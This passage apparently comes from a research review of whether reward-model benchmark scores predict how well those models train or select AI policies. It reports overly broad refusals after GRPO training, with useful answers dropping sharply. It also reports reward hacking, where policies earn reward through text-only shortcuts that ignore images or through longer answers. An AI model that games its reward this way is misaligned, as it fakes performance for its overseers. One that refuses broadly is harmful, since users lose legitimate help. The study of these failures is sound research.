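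| 4B policy | Safe | Effective | Both | Average over eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.7% | 92.2% | 40.7% | 70.9 |
| PPO | 50.3% | 88.0% | 43.1% | 72.0 |
| GRPO | 70.7% | 24.0% | 9.6% | 70.5 |
| PrefMind | 50.3% | 89.2% | 43.7% | 73.3 |

GRPO made the policy much safer but much less useful, which Zou and colleagues think may be due to overly broad refusals. After GRPO, 24.0% of the policy's answers were effective, compared with 88.0% after PPO. Both methods apparently used a scalar reward, so the difference suggests that the training method can matter as much as the accuracy of the reward. PrefMind, the researchers' own method, gave the largest average gain, although PPO and GRPO had higher preference accuracy. In PrefMind, the policy and a second model discuss preference pairs, and the policy then tries to improve on the chosen answer. When the researchers gave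 judging more weight in PrefMind's training, the policy judged pairs 1.5 points more accurately, but its own answers improved less.

In *You Only Judge Once*, GRPO training with the paper's 4B reward model, which had high benchmark scores, improved a policy's open-ended answers and preserved its performance on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. But a test with only one reward model can't show whether its benchmark scores predicted the gain.

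One likely failure with images is that the policy learns to earn high rewards through text alone. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimization pushing policies towards high-reward wording that bypasses the image. A reward model with the text shortcuts described in the previous section would encourage this. Rewards meant to prevent it can create new shortcuts. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments with models from 2B to 32B parameters, noisy rewards for keywords about visual evidence created such shortcuts, while rewards that checked the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking.

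### Results from text models

Researchers have studied this question longer for text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three text benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training the same 8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

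*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained text reward models from 7B to 72B parameters and used each to train the same policy. RewardBench scores generally tracked the quality of the reward models, but a higher score did not always produce a better policy. Vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

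*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports weak rank correlations between its scores and later results, 0.26 for Best-of-N selection and 0.37 for training with PPO. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared. With six models, a correlation of 0.26 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.9, so these results are weak evidence that benchmark scores fail to predict usefulness, just as the VL-RewardBench correlations are weak evidence of a close relationship.

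*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests one reason why pairwise accuracy is an imperfect predictor of usefulness. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings do no harm in reinforcement learning and a few even help. For example, misranking two answers that the policy would almost never write should matter little. The paper's alternative scores weight errors by their likely harm. These scores usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

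### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the range of judges compared. The high correlations come from groups of six or seven general models, and the Best-of-4 gains in *DT2IT-MRM* come from reward models up to 18 points apart on VL-RewardBench. The 2B and 8B reward models in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* are only 1.3 points apart on the same benchmark. That gap is within the benchmark's sampling error, so it shouldn't be expected to predict much.

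How well benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness also depends on where the answers come from. Benchmark pairs often compare answers from different models, or an original answer with an edited copy, whereas Best-of-N selection compares one model's answers to the same prompt. In Hu and colleagues' reasoning results for Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5 is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but not when both answers come from the same model. A developer selecting among one model's answers would therefore have little reason to prefer GPT-5 as the judge.

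Even for one policy, the best judge can depend on the task. Of the two reward models with equal scores but different rewards, the one trained on edits that CLIP could detect was 3.8 points better than the 8B model at selecting captions, as measured by CHAIRs, but 2.9 points worse at selecting answers to questions.

Selection and training also depend on different parts of a judge's ranking. Best-of-N needs only the top-ranked answer to be good, DPO needs a useful contrast between two answers, and reinforcement learning needs rewards that stay reliable on answers the policy has never produced. The evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness is strongest for selection among widely different judges and weakest for reinforcement learning, where two text judges with comparable scores led to opposite results.

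A better test would compare many judges with similar benchmark scores, using the same policy for both selection and training. It would need about 16 judges to distinguish an observed correlation of 0.5 from zero.
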